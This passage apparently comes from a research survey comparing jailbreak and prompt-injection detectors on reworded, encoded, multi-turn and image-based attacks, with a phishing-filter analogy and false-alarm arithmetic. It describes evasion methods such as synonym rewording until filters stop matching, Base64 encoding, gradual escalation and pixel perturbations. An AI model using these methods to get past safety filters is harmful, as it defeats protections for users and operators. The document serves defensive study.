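| Classifier on embeddings | 94.4% | 95.5% | 82.2% |
| Classifier with structural features (best of three) | 94.7% | 95.5% | 82.2% |
| Prototypes only | 94.1% | 95.2% | 80.5% |

The structural features added almost nothing, presumably because the embeddings already contained the same information. The prototypes did nearly as well as the classifier on the two datasets of prompts, and slightly worse on BeaverTails, which pairs questions with answers.

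Retraining the embedding model made a much bigger difference, raising the prototypes' accuracy on WildJailbreak by 16.5 points, from about 79%. Some of that dataset's harmless prompts look like jailbreaks. A filter that only recognised templates would have flagged many of them, so the retrained model must have learned more than what a jailbreak template looks like.

Much of this learning did not carry over to new data. When Qiu and Li trained on one dataset and tested on another, average accuracy over 12 combinations was 70.3% for the classifier and 71.9% for the prototypes. The prototypes flagged fewer harmless inputs than the classifier (32.6% against 47.3%) but missed more harmful ones (26.1% against 16.7%). These averages are slightly inflated because two of the combinations had some prompts in both the development and the test data.

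## When known attacks are rewritten, which detectors still catch them?

A fair comparison tests every detector on the same attacks before and after rewriting, with the false-alarm rate held constant. Most published tests do only part of this. Many also count encoding and translation as rewriting, although detecting an encoded prompt is quite different from detecting a paraphrase.

### Keyword rules

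Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested a filter made of eight regular expressions for well-known jailbreak phrases. It blocked all six jailbreaks in a fixed set, but only 4 of 20 in a broader one. Maiorano then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each of the 20, and the filter blocked 5 of the 100 paraphrases.

The size of the drop from 20% to 5% is uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals are 8% to 42% and 2% to 11%. Five paraphrases of one prompt also provide less evidence than five unrelated prompts would. Some drop was almost guaranteed, because Gemini had instructions to avoid the original's trigger words. The filter's failure to catch 16 of the 20 original jailbreaks is more striking.

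The test counted blocked prompts, so it doesn't show how many paraphrases would still have worked. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) checked whether altered attacks still worked, using 20 prompt injections hidden in program files that an AI agent had to analyse. After a small change in punctuation, a regular expression flagged none of the 20. But 8 still worked on an agent running the model Qwen3-8B, down from 20, and 10 worked on one running the larger OSS-120B, down from 13.

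Regular expressions can catch some paraphrased attacks. A system in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) caught 22 of 30 paraphrased injections in business documents and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 clean documents. It caught the injections with regular expressions and a matcher that uses a substitution matrix, a table of which items can stand in for which. Its detector for sudden changes of style caught none of the 30 by itself because the injected sentences matched the calm tone of the surrounding text.

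A list of patterns is probably better at catching reworded injections meant to extract a model's instructions than reworded jailbreak templates. Such an injection has to refer to the instructions somehow, which limits its vocabulary, while a jailbreak template can be built around any story and so has fewer predictable phrases to match.

### Adapting to a new attack from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024), the best-known comparison of keyword rules with other methods, tested how well a defence could adapt after seeing only a few examples of a new jailbreak. It used six attack strategies and three target models: GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

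They first had a language model generate 1,000 imitations of the observed attacks for each strategy, with different harmful requests. Five defences then learned from the observed attacks and the imitations:

- Regular expressions, which another language model wrote for each attack. The model had up to five tries to write a pattern that matched the attack and none of a set of harmless prompts.
- A simple classifier trained on embeddings.
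- A guard model (a language model that screens prompts) that received the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt as examples.
- The same guard model after further training on the attacks and on harmless prompts.
- A reminder of the model's principles, which the system appended to the user's prompt.

Given one example of each strategy, the regular expressions and the retrained guard model each cut successful attacks more than 15-fold. The new attacks used the same strategies with different requests. Some of these strategies rely on largely fixed text, so many test prompts were probably close to payload swaps, which a good pattern should catch.

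Peng and colleagues then tested variants the defences had not seen. The regular expressions and the embedding classifier lost more of their effectiveness than either version of the guard model did. The retrained guard model did best, cutting successful attacks by 99.6% on the versions it had seen and 93.6% on the new variants.

These variants provide little evidence about paraphrase, because none of the six strategies simply rewords a known template. In three, the attacker encoded, translated or misspelt part of the text. In the other three, the attacker moved the request to a new setting, added an instruction or supplied more examples.

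The retrained guard model also benefited most from the imitations. Using all 1,000 per strategy instead of none cut the average attack success rate across familiar versions and variants from 12% to about 1.3%. The same change only roughly halved the success rates against the regular expressions and the embedding classifier. A guard model can learn what all the imitations have in common, whereas a pattern written for one may catch few others.

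All five defences blocked more harmless prompts than before, though the retrained guard model blocked only a few more. The harmless prompts used in training and testing both came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The guard model may therefore have learned to recognise WildChat prompts, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, and it could do worse on other traffic.

### Matching summaries of the strategy

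If an attacker changes the wording but keeps the trick, a filter could compare tricks. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, built a system called EDDF that does this in four steps:

1. A language model lists the tricks in each known jailbreak and combines them into a short summary, leaving out the details of the harmful request.
2. After some quality checks, EDDF stores an embedding of each summary in a database.
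3. The language model summarises each new prompt in the same way, and EDDF looks for stored summaries with a cosine similarity above 0.5.
4. The language model receives the new prompt, its summary, and the five closest known attacks with their summaries. It then decides whether the prompt is a jailbreak. If no stored summary is close enough, EDDF classifies the prompt directly.

The summary of the Marta prompt might be "assigns a character and asks for an answer in that character's voice", and the summary of the radio play might be "has an invented character answer the question in a scene". These summaries have similar meanings, although the two prompts share almost no wording. But they describe only the trick and leave out the request, which in both prompts is just how to boil an egg, so EDDF needs the fourth step.

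Xiang and colleagues tested EDDF on known jailbreaks and on versions rewritten by eight methods, with Qwen-Plus as the target model. They compared it with several other defences, including three of Peng and colleagues' filters.

| Filter | Attack success, original | Attack success, rewritten | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 46.0% | 65.2% | 8.7% |
| Embedding classifier | 36.4% | 44.7% | 12.3% |
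| Guard model given similar examples | 71.5% | 80.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.0% | 42.4% | 8.3% |
| EDDF | 5.8% | 5.7% | 2.2% |

Rewriting the attacks lowered the regular expressions' score by 19 points and the embedding classifier's by 8, but it didn't affect EDDF's. EDDF's false-alarm rate is impressive because some of the harmless prompts sounded dangerous and others were ordinary requests disguised with jailbreak tricks.

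However, the comparison leaves out the retrained guard model, which had done best in Peng and colleagues' tests. The rewriting methods also favour a system that can decode text. Five of the eight encode, translate or scramble the prompt, and the other three mostly give the request a new role or story. The embedding of a scrambled text captures little of its meaning, while a capable language model may be able to unscramble it before writing the summary, so EDDF's lead could be smaller on plain paraphrases.

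Fewer attacks succeeded against Llama Guard after rewriting than before. Llama Guard may have caught more of the rewritten attacks, or the target model may have failed to understand some of them.

### How much of EDDF's success comes from matching?

In EDDF, a match only determines which known attacks the language model sees before it decides whether to block a prompt. Xiang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives the results on the rewritten attacks.

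| Version of EDDF | Attack success | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Known attacks stored as full prompts | 15.2% | 10.8% |
| New prompt not summarised | 21.7% | 9.4% |
| No summaries at all | 21.6% | 22.1% |
| No final judgement: the closest match decides | 35.4% | 36.3% |

Removing the final judgement hurt performance the most. It left a filter that only matched similar strategies, which wasn't clearly better than the ordinary embedding classifier. The filter let fewer attacks succeed (35.4% against 44.7%) but flagged about three times as many harmless prompts (36.3% against 12.3%). Some of the harmless prompts used the same strategies as real jailbreaks, so the filter was bound to flag many of them. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic.

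With the judgement in place, adding the summaries still cut attack success from 21.6% to 5.7% and false alarms from 22.1% to 2.2%. But no version has the judgement without the matching, so the experiment doesn't show how well the language model would do without any examples. The closest comparison is Intention Analysis, which has the target model work out a prompt's purpose before answering. Its attack success rate was 25.4% on the rewritten attacks, and its false-alarm rate was 34.9%. This suggests that the retrieved examples help, but Intention Analysis's instructions also differ from EDDF's in other ways.

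EDDF's headline figures may be somewhat optimistic. Retrieving 3, 7 or 10 examples instead of 5 raised attack success to between 9.1% and 9.6%, and false alarms to between 7.6% and 10.2%. Both rates were also higher at similarity thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 than at 0.5. If Xiang and colleagues chose their settings using the same prompts they report results on, the rates on new prompts would probably be closer to those of the neighbouring settings.

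The system also needs a capable language model. With Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen-Plus, attack success was 25.9% and the false-alarm rate was 17.2%. With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rates were 24.7% and 12.7%. For both models, each rate was at least four times as high as with Qwen-Plus, though Xiang and colleagues describe the increases as slight.

A language model's judgement can also vary with its instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to look for prompt injections in documents and emails. With a plain instruction, it caught 11.0% of them and flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93.0% but flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. So part of any advantage a judge has over a similarity filter may come from careful wording of its instructions.

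Language models are poor at listing the tricks in an attack, which weakens the summarising step. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 read whole conversations and identified only 22% of the broad types of jailbreaking technique in them, or 26% when given a list of types to choose from. But long conversations are harder than single prompts, and matching can work with incomplete summaries, because the summaries of a stored attack and a new one can still be similar if the model overlooks the same trick in both.

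### Synonyms against a similarity matcher

Other systems also store strategies. *Spider-Sense* (2026) builds its database of attacks on AI agents from similar summaries. Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent stores both about 2,400 attack prompts and summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaking, which allows a comparison of the two kinds of matching.

Comparing prompts with the strategy summaries was enough to detect most of the nine types of attack that Chang and colleagues examined well. But comparing them with the stored prompts worked better for PAIR and a related method, TAP, because these attacks vary so much that a general description of the strategy often doesn't fit them.

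Chang and colleagues also tested the prompt matcher on reworded attacks. They had GPT-4o-mini replace words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreaks. The model reworded each one for up to 20 rounds, stopping once it no longer matched anything in the reference set.

| Stage | Reworded prompts that got through | Share of all 1,440 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with stored prompts | 232 | 16.1% |
| Comparison with strategy summaries as well | 48 | 3.3% |
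| Target model gave a harmful answer | 20 | 1.4% |

The prompt matcher still caught about 84% of the attacks after they were reworded specifically to avoid a match. A text fingerprint would probably have done much worse, since replacing a fifth of the words is usually enough to defeat one. This is good evidence that embeddings can match prompts even when words are replaced with synonyms. However, replacing words one by one keeps the order of the sentences and most of the original plan, so many of these prompts are closer to heavily edited copies than to full paraphrases. The reference set probably also contained some of the templates in the test, because both drew on the same public collections.

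Rewording made the attacks less successful overall. The share of jailbreaks that passed both comparisons fell from 6.9% to 3.3%, and the share that obtained a harmful answer fell from 4.9% to 1.4%. The synonyms may have weakened the attacks or made their tricks easier for the language model to detect. In tests reported in *SelfGrader* (2026), some detectors remained effective against attackers who adapted to the detectors' feedback, while others did badly, so results on a fixed set of rewrites can be too optimistic.

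GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. One was a request for a debugging exercise for interns, which matched a stored "jailbreak" that was an instruction to act as a coding tutor. That entry came from a public collection and also appears harmless. Removing such entries would reduce false alarms without making the threshold stricter.

### Detectors compared at the same false-alarm rate

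In the tests so far, each detector had a different false-alarm rate, which makes the detectors hard to rank. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) avoided this problem in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They measured how often each of 15 language models refused harmless prompts, then set every detector's threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. The median false-alarm rate was 4.5%.

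Their test set has 1,712 harmful prompts reworded to look harmless and 536 harmless prompts reworded to look harmful. Some of the harmful prompts use slang, technical terms or misspellings, some add a persuasive justification, and 300 are wrapped in a jailbreak. Of the harmless prompts, 300 are wrapped in the same sort of jailbreak, and the rest contain a word or two that sounds violent or criminal.

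The ranking score in the table is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The word-count classifier uses single words and pairs of words, giving more weight to rarer ones. It and the two embedding classifiers were trained on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples.

| Detector | Ranking score, ordinary prompts | Ranking score, reworded prompts | Reworded harmful prompts caught |
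|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.96–0.98 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Embeddings, simple classifier | 0.98–0.99 | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Embeddings, small neural network | 0.98–0.99 | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The language model's own refusals | not applicable | not applicable | 32.1% |

All the detectors were nearly perfect on ordinary prompts, so a test without rewording would have shown little difference between them. On the reworded prompts, the embedding classifiers caught 9 to 11 points more than the word-count classifier, but they still missed about two thirds of the harmful prompts and did little better than the models' own refusals.

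This tests how well the detectors recognise harmful requests in general. Unlike a matcher for known attacks, they had no reference set containing the originals of the reworded prompts, so GuardrailAgent's 84% and the 35% here measure different abilities. The harmless prompts were also unusually difficult, and on everyday traffic the thresholds could have been looser without causing more false alarms.

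Llama Guard did best, but guard models also react to changes in wording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased a language model's answers and checked whether the verdicts changed. Half of the answers that Llama Guard 3 had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe, while only 0.25% of those it had confidently rated safe had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe.

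Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give similar scores to all paraphrases of an answer. For Llama Guard 3, the share of answers whose verdict changed when they were paraphrased, averaged across confident and uncertain ratings, fell from 44.5% to 24.7%. Its accuracy on a standard safety test rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, so it didn't become more consistent by rating everything safe. Similar training on paraphrased prompts might help a jailbreak filter, but this experiment covered only answers.

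### Separating the goal from the framing

Persuasive framing weakened Latent Guard, one of the detectors that Mishra and colleagues tested, more than surface rewording did. Latent Guard uses a language model's internal signals while the model processes a prompt. With 2,000 training examples of each kind, surface rewording lowered its ranking score by 0.02, while adding a persuasive justification lowered it by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model. A different classifier trained on the same kind of signals avoided this drop, and its ranking score on prompts with persuasive framing was 0.11 higher than that of the simple embedding classifier.

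This suggests that a model's internal signals contain information about framing that an ordinary embedding misses. Farzam and colleagues' add-on tries to isolate that information by representing a prompt's goal (roughly the payload) and its framing (roughly the template) as separate lists of numbers.

For training data, they had GPT-4.1 change either the goal or the framing of harmful and harmless prompts. Adding each goal in plain words brought the total to 6,269 prompts, which gave 86,824 pairs with the same goal and 89,419 with the same framing. The add-on learns by minimising

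loss = contrastive loss + λ₁ × overlap + λ₂ × reconstruction error

The contrastive loss applies the formula given earlier to the goal lists and the framing lists separately. The overlap is the average squared dot product of a prompt's two lists, so it penalises lists that contain the same information. The reconstruction error measures how badly the two lists together reproduce the model's original signals. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part.

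The separation between goal and framing is far from complete. For Llama-3-8B, framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing lists, while goal explained 18%. The goal lists were better separated, with goal explaining 37% of the variation and framing 18%. Farzam and colleagues didn't aim to make goal and framing fully independent, because not every goal makes sense in every framing.

Their detector, FrameShield, learns what harmless framing looks like from about 1,200 harmless prompts, so it doesn't need a reference set of attacks. It rescales a new prompt's framing list to z₁, z₂, …, z_d, ordering the directions by how much harmless prompts vary along them. It then ignores the first r directions, which account for 80% of that variation, and adds up the squares of the rest:

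s(x) = z²₍ᵣ₊₁₎ + … + z²₍d₎

A prompt's framing scores high when it differs from the harmless examples in ways that those examples rarely differ from each other. Farzam and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of harmless prompts should exceed it.

The better version of FrameShield, which chooses the most informative layer of the language model, had an accuracy between 74% and 94% on eight models. JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses internal signals, had between 59% and 75%. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, but a rough detection rate follows if half the test prompts were harmless and FrameShield flagged 5% of those:

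detection rate = 2 × accuracy − 0.95

For Llama-3-8B, an accuracy of 76% gives a detection rate of 57%. These rates imply an F1 score of 0.70, close to the reported 0.69, so the assumptions are plausible. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best case, an accuracy of 94% gives a detection rate of 93%. The method's performance therefore depends heavily on which model supplies the signals.

The prompts in this test came from the same collection as the training data, and GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, starting from PAIR attacks. Templates written by people may use framings that were not in the add-on's training data. FrameShield could also flag a harmless question wrapped in an elaborate role-play, since its decision depends mostly on the framing and little on the goal.

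## Where does the comparison with email layout break down?

The comparison is appealing because people share and reuse phishing kits and jailbreak templates in similar ways. Many of them could not have written the kit or template themselves. They mostly change the replaceable parts, such as the link in an email or the request in a jailbreak, and leave the rest alone. So if comparing whole emails catches reused kits, comparing whole prompts should catch reused templates.

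Matching email layouts works partly because attackers reuse them and partly because changing the layout may spoil the attack. Jailbreak prompts have a similar constraint only if they must keep certain features to work.

### What an attacker has to keep

A fake message from a bank has to look right to the person who opens it, but the sender can rewrite every sentence without changing the design. Abnormal AI's *How HTMLMIX Uses AI to Help Cybercriminals Evade Email Security Filters* describes a criminal tool that restructures an email's code and inserts AI-generated synonyms while preserving the email's appearance, which is what a screenshot matcher such as Pisco compares. Abnormal AI sells email security, so it has an interest in publicising such threats, but its account fits the finding that phishing pages match in screenshots far more often than in code.

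A jailbreak sent as plain text has no visual layout separate from its words. The model receives only words, and they make up the template's structure (the role, the rules, the place for the request). Taking a screenshot of the prompt wouldn't help, because at the small size a perceptual hash uses, two unrelated paragraphs of similar length look like nearly the same grey block, while a paraphrase that runs two lines longer looks different.

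The comparison therefore breaks down when a prompt is paraphrased, because a reworded email keeps its layout while a reworded prompt keeps only its meaning and plan. The comparison holds well for payload swaps. Both kinds of matching struggle with attacks that share only a strategy, since a newly designed email doesn't have the old layout either.

A jailbreak has to keep the harmful request in some form and produce a harmful answer. That answer may be the closest counterpart to the forged logo, since the attack fails without it. GuardrailAgent's second check compares each answer with stored harmful ones. Chang and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks that had drawn unsafe answers from the model ChatGLM3-6B, and it caught only 15.9% of those that the prompt checks had missed. These were the hardest cases, but AutoDefense, a group of AI agents that judges only the answers, caught just 47.3% of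 the full set. Harmful answers evidently vary too much for similarity to earlier ones to identify them reliably.

### How many wordings work?

However, a jailbreak may depend on its exact wording more than the argument so far implies. If only a few wordings work, attackers will keep using them even when rewriting takes little effort.

GuardrailAgent's synonym test offers some support. Before rewording, about 71% of the jailbreaks that passed both comparisons obtained a harmful answer (4.9% out of 6.9%). After rewording, about 42% did (1.4% out of 3.3%). So the attacks that escaped detection seem to have become weaker, although the two groups contained different jailbreaks and the reworded group had only 48.

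Other results suggest that many wordings work. *GitInject* (2026) paraphrased two successful prompt injections ten times each, changing the order of sections as well as the phrasing, and all twenty paraphrases succeeded. The test covered one model and ran each paraphrase once. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tried three system prompts for PAIR. After three rounds of revision, the best prompt succeeded on 69% of requests against Mistral-7B, while at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. For the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 75% and 93%. An attacker who fails with one approach can often succeed with another, at least against small models.

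How useful similarity matching is probably depends on the model. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak costs far more on some leading models than on others. Someone who has spent thousands of dollars on a template has good reason to reuse it, and to worry that rewording will break it. Similarity matching may be most useful on models that are already hard to jailbreak, but most of these tests used weak ones.

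### Cheap rewriting and quick feedback

Language models have made rewriting cheap for both phishers and jailbreakers. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, put the cost of a personalised phishing email at about $0.03, including the search for information about its recipient. Rewording a jailbreak doesn't require that search, so it should cost no more unless the text is very long.

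Spending a few cents on a rewrite helps a jailbreaker more than an email sender, because the rewritten jailbreak has no old layout for a filter to match. The low cost matters most for edited copies and paraphrases, because someone who would once have changed a few words by hand can now ask for a complete paraphrase with no more effort.

A chatbot user also finds out within seconds whether an attempt worked, while a phisher may never learn whether a filter junked an email without a test account behind the same filter. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, additional rounds of revision raised PAIR's success rate with all three system prompts and on both models. Repeated revision tends to produce paraphrases and new texts that use the same strategy, which are the hardest variants to match.

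An attacker can sometimes succeed by repeating the same request, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) collected 100 responses to each unchanged request from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The success rate was 50%, as judged by a Qwen3 model. This repetition is easy to spot because the prompts are identical.

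They also compared rewriting with DeepInception, a known jailbreak method. Which of the two did better depended on the number and arrangement of attempts.

### Short messages and long conversations

Jailbreaks typed by hand can be much shorter than the templates people share online. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, 48 students each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Their 1,364 conversations averaged 177 words over about three messages. That is about 60 words per message, far fewer than in the shared jailbreaks Shen and colleagues collected.

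A short template is harder to recognise even when the attacker changes only the request, because the request makes up more of the message. A filter can still search the message for the stored template, but a short template is more likely to appear in a harmless prompt by chance. Email matchers have a similar weakness with very short messages.

The students' results also give one reason to use matching. The well-known "Do Anything Now" prompts worked in 7 of 22 conversations (32%), compared with 14% of all conversations. An old template that any reference set would contain was still among the more effective attacks on this small model.

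Attacks spread over several turns are a more serious problem. An email usually reaches the filter whole, but a chat user can begin with innocent questions and move towards the harmful one step by step. A filter that checks one message at a time may find nothing to match, even if the attacker is following a known script word for word. Joining the user's messages before comparing them would let the filter match a fixed script, including copies that have been edited or given a new payload. But an attacker who adapts each question to the model's last answer will produce a different conversation each time, and these conversations may have only their strategy in common.

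In the students' data, gradual escalation was the only technique in 36 conversations and succeeded in 12 of them. The sample is small, but a one-third success rate is well above the overall rate. The researchers also gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks, drawn from all the techniques. It recognised 65.9% as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% when it also received a list of known techniques. This tested GPT-5's judgement rather than similarity matching, and it included no harmless conversations, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

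### Encoded text

A filter can compare screenshots of emails because the recipient has to be able to read them. A prompt only has to be readable by a model, and models can follow some text that most people can't read, such as Base64.

Encoding only the request is a payload swap, and the plain-text template around it still matches. Encoding the whole prompt hides the template too, so even an exact copy of a stored attack no longer matches. A filter can decode a standard encoding such as Base64 before comparing, but it has to recognise the encoding first.

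In tests by Chang and colleagues, PromptGuard and OpenAI's moderation filter caught no Base64 attacks, while Llama Guard 4 caught all of them and GuardrailAgent caught 98.1%. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and role-plays, so the results don't show whether the successful detectors recognized the harmful requests or simply flagged encoded text.

Encoding an attack can also make it fail. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, encoding and related disguises had the lowest success rate of the seven technique families, at 9.4%, not far above the 6.4% for conversations that used no technique. Some published success rates for unusual languages are much too high. Nguyen and colleagues measured 96.0% for attacks in languages with little training data when a keyword rule judged the answers, but 2.7% when Qwen3 judged them under stricter instructions. Keyword rules typically look for stock phrases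 of refusal, so they can count a confused reply as a success.

### Comparing the order of parts

Plain prompts do have some structure that a filter could compare separately from the wording. Many contain headings, numbered rules or speaker labels, and the order of a prompt's parts is also structure. The Marta prompt assigns a role, tells the model to stay in it, introduces a sailor and ends with a question. Its paraphrase does these things in nearly the same order, so a filter that compared outlines might match the two.

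*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) applies a related idea to skills, which are instruction files that tell an AI agent how to do a task. It groups malicious skills into families by structure. One family contains two files with different hashes but the same section order and the same steps for summarising YouTube transcripts. A reviewer who didn't know how the benchmark had grouped them judged with high confidence that they shared a template. However, the main difference between them was an added block of prerequisites, so the pair is closer to an edited copy than a paraphrase, and a text fingerprint might have matched it too.

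Attackers can also abandon structure more easily in a prompt than in a forged email. A bank's customers expect its logo at the top, but a model doesn't need headings, and the paraphrased injections in *GitInject* still worked after their sections were reordered. Harmless role-plays often have the same outline as the Marta prompt, so an outline match would need support from other evidence. A match between strategy summaries would also need support, since this method produced many false alarms without a language model's final judgement.

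### Phishing that persuades through words

Email filters can't rely on a fixed layout either. Language models can write a different message for each recipient, and *PiMRef* (2025) points out that such emails need not follow any template. A message posing as a note from a colleague needs no logo or distinctive design, so a matcher has only the words to compare, as it does with a jailbreak.

As part of a university's security training, Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to about 7,700 people, who clicked on 10.0% of the emails personalised by a program and 3.9% of the generic ones. The program searched the web for each person's email address, had language models summarise what it found, and wrote a message based on the summary. Generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a language model had written them, so the higher click rate came from personalisation. People clicked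 on 24.2% of the emails personalised by hand.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reported much higher click rates. Among 101 participants, fully automated phishing emails had a click rate of 54%, the same as emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because this study was far smaller and its recipients may have differed in wariness. Both studies still found that automatically personalised messages worked better than generic ones.

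Criminals don't necessarily use language models in the ways researchers have shown to be possible. According to Columbia Engineering, a 2025 study with the security company Barracuda found that AI now writes more than half of spam. Its lead author said that attackers were mainly using AI to correct typos and grammar, not to change their strategies. An email with better grammar can keep its old layout, so screenshot matching should still work on many of these campaigns, though it helps much less against personalised emails.

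### Prompts sent as pictures

Many models accept images, so an attacker can put a request into a picture instead of typing it. A filter can compare these pictures by how they look.

The simplest version is a picture of written text. In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors recognise harm in such pictures or only their style. They took pictures of harmful requests, varied the font, size and colour, and covered parts of the text. They first mixed these with ordinary harmless images, then replaced the ordinary images with harmless questions rendered in the same style and altered in the same ways. The table shows each detector's ranking score, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

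| Detector | Harmless inputs are ordinary images | Harmless inputs are pictures of text |
|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| HiddenDetect, 7B model | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| HiddenDetect, 13B model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| SelfGuard | 0.999 | 0.998 |

JailDAM compares each input with stored descriptions of unsafe concepts. Its performance fell almost to chance, which suggests that much of its earlier success came from detecting that a picture contained text. The smaller HiddenDetect, which uses a model's internal signals, rated most of the harmless pictures as more suspicious than the harmful ones. A matcher based on appearance would have the same problem, because style shows how someone delivered a request but not what the request asks for.

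SelfGuard avoided the drop. It learns from harmless pairs of images and text, and from versions altered to resemble attacks. It then checks whether the image and text fit together, whether they come close to harmful concepts, and whether the format seems manipulative. But the harmful and harmless texts came from different collections, so SelfGuard may have detected differences between the collections other than harmfulness.

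Some attackers instead alter a picture's pixels in ways that a person can't see but that change the model's response. A perceptual hash is no use here, since it ignores small changes by design. Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, found a way to match such pictures to known attacks. Their program hides 99% of the image at random, repeats this 50 times, and averages the embeddings of the results. Subtracting the embedding of the full image gives a list of numbers h(x), which describes how the embedding reacts to the masking. The score is

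s(x) = cosine similarity between h(x) and the average h of the stored attacks

With 32 stored attacks, the ranking score was about 0.93 for jailbreaks and 0.92 for images carrying hidden instructions. With 64, both rose to about 0.95. This is the most encouraging result for matching images against a small reference set. But the stored and tested images probably came from the same attack methods, so an attacker using a different method might escape detection.

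Results on screenshots are worse. Some AI agents browse the web by looking at screenshots, which may contain injected instructions. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. After training on other kinds of malicious image, a classifier built on CLIP embeddings, the kind Pisco uses, caught 2.9% of the malicious images and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones. When trained on one of the web attacks instead, it either missed most attacks of other kinds or raised more false alarms, on up to 20% of harmless screenshots.

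Appearance can still reveal attacks that are hard to detect from text. GPT-4o flagged 75% of the screenshots with injected pop-up windows but only 0.9% of the corresponding text. However, it judged each screenshot on its own instead of comparing it with known attacks. It caught none of the screenshots in which the attacker had made only invisible changes to pixels.

*SnapGuard* (2026) combines the two sources of evidence. It measures how sharply brightness varies across a screenshot, because injected content tends to make an area unusually smooth, and it extracts the text with character recognition. If a jailbreak were sent as a picture, a filter could extract the text and compare it with the same reference set it uses for typed prompts, but it would have the same difficulty with paraphrases.

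## What happens when a matcher runs on live traffic?

On live traffic, harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so even a matcher with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct alerts. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its matcher catches 92% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about what the embedding filter in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* achieved on its best dataset. The matcher flags 920 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, so only 8% of its 10,910 alerts are correct.

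If attacks make up a share π of the traffic, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| Attacks per million prompts | False-alarm rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 920 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 920 | 999 | 48% |
| 100 | 1% | 92 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
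| 100 | 0.1% | 92 | 1,000 | 8% |

The rows for 0.1% are optimistic, because a stricter threshold would also miss more attacks.

Piet and colleagues collected roughly 19,700 prompts from WildChat to use as harmless examples, and found 54 jailbreaks among them, or one in 365. They read only the 1,200 prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from a test model, so they probably missed some. But WildChat was free, which may have attracted more jailbreakers than a paid service would.

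Test data usually contains a much larger share of attacks than live traffic does. Attacks make up about 17% of Piet and colleagues' benchmark, so if a detector caught 98% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%, 95% of its alerts there would be real attacks. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, that share would fall to 9%.

Each of a matcher's alerts points to a particular stored attack, which makes a large number of alerts easier to review. An analyst can look at all the matches for one entry together and delete the entry if most are harmless.

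### Role-players and researchers

False alarms will fall mostly on people whose ordinary prompts look like jailbreaks. A person who writes interactive fiction may start every session with instructions like Marta's and be blocked every time, while most users never notice the filter. If false alarms instead occurred at random, someone who sends 50 prompts a day would have a 39% chance of at least one wrong block per day at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a 5% chance at 0.1%.

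An average false-alarm rate can hide frequent mistakes on role-play prompts. Piet and colleagues left out the harmless prompts from one of their sources because most came from forums about role-play and world-building, which don't represent ordinary use. That is reasonable for estimating an average, but it removed many of the harmless prompts that a template matcher would be most likely to flag. If role-play made up 1% of a service's harmless traffic and the matcher flagged a tenth of it, those mistakes alone would produce an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

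Security researchers, teachers and moderators also paste known jailbreaks into a model to ask how they work, and no similarity threshold will separate such a prompt from an attack. The security company dogesec, writing about lists of malicious prompts, says the same text can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. An operator could exempt approved accounts or add another check that examines the request in the rest of the prompt.

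### Blocking or checking again

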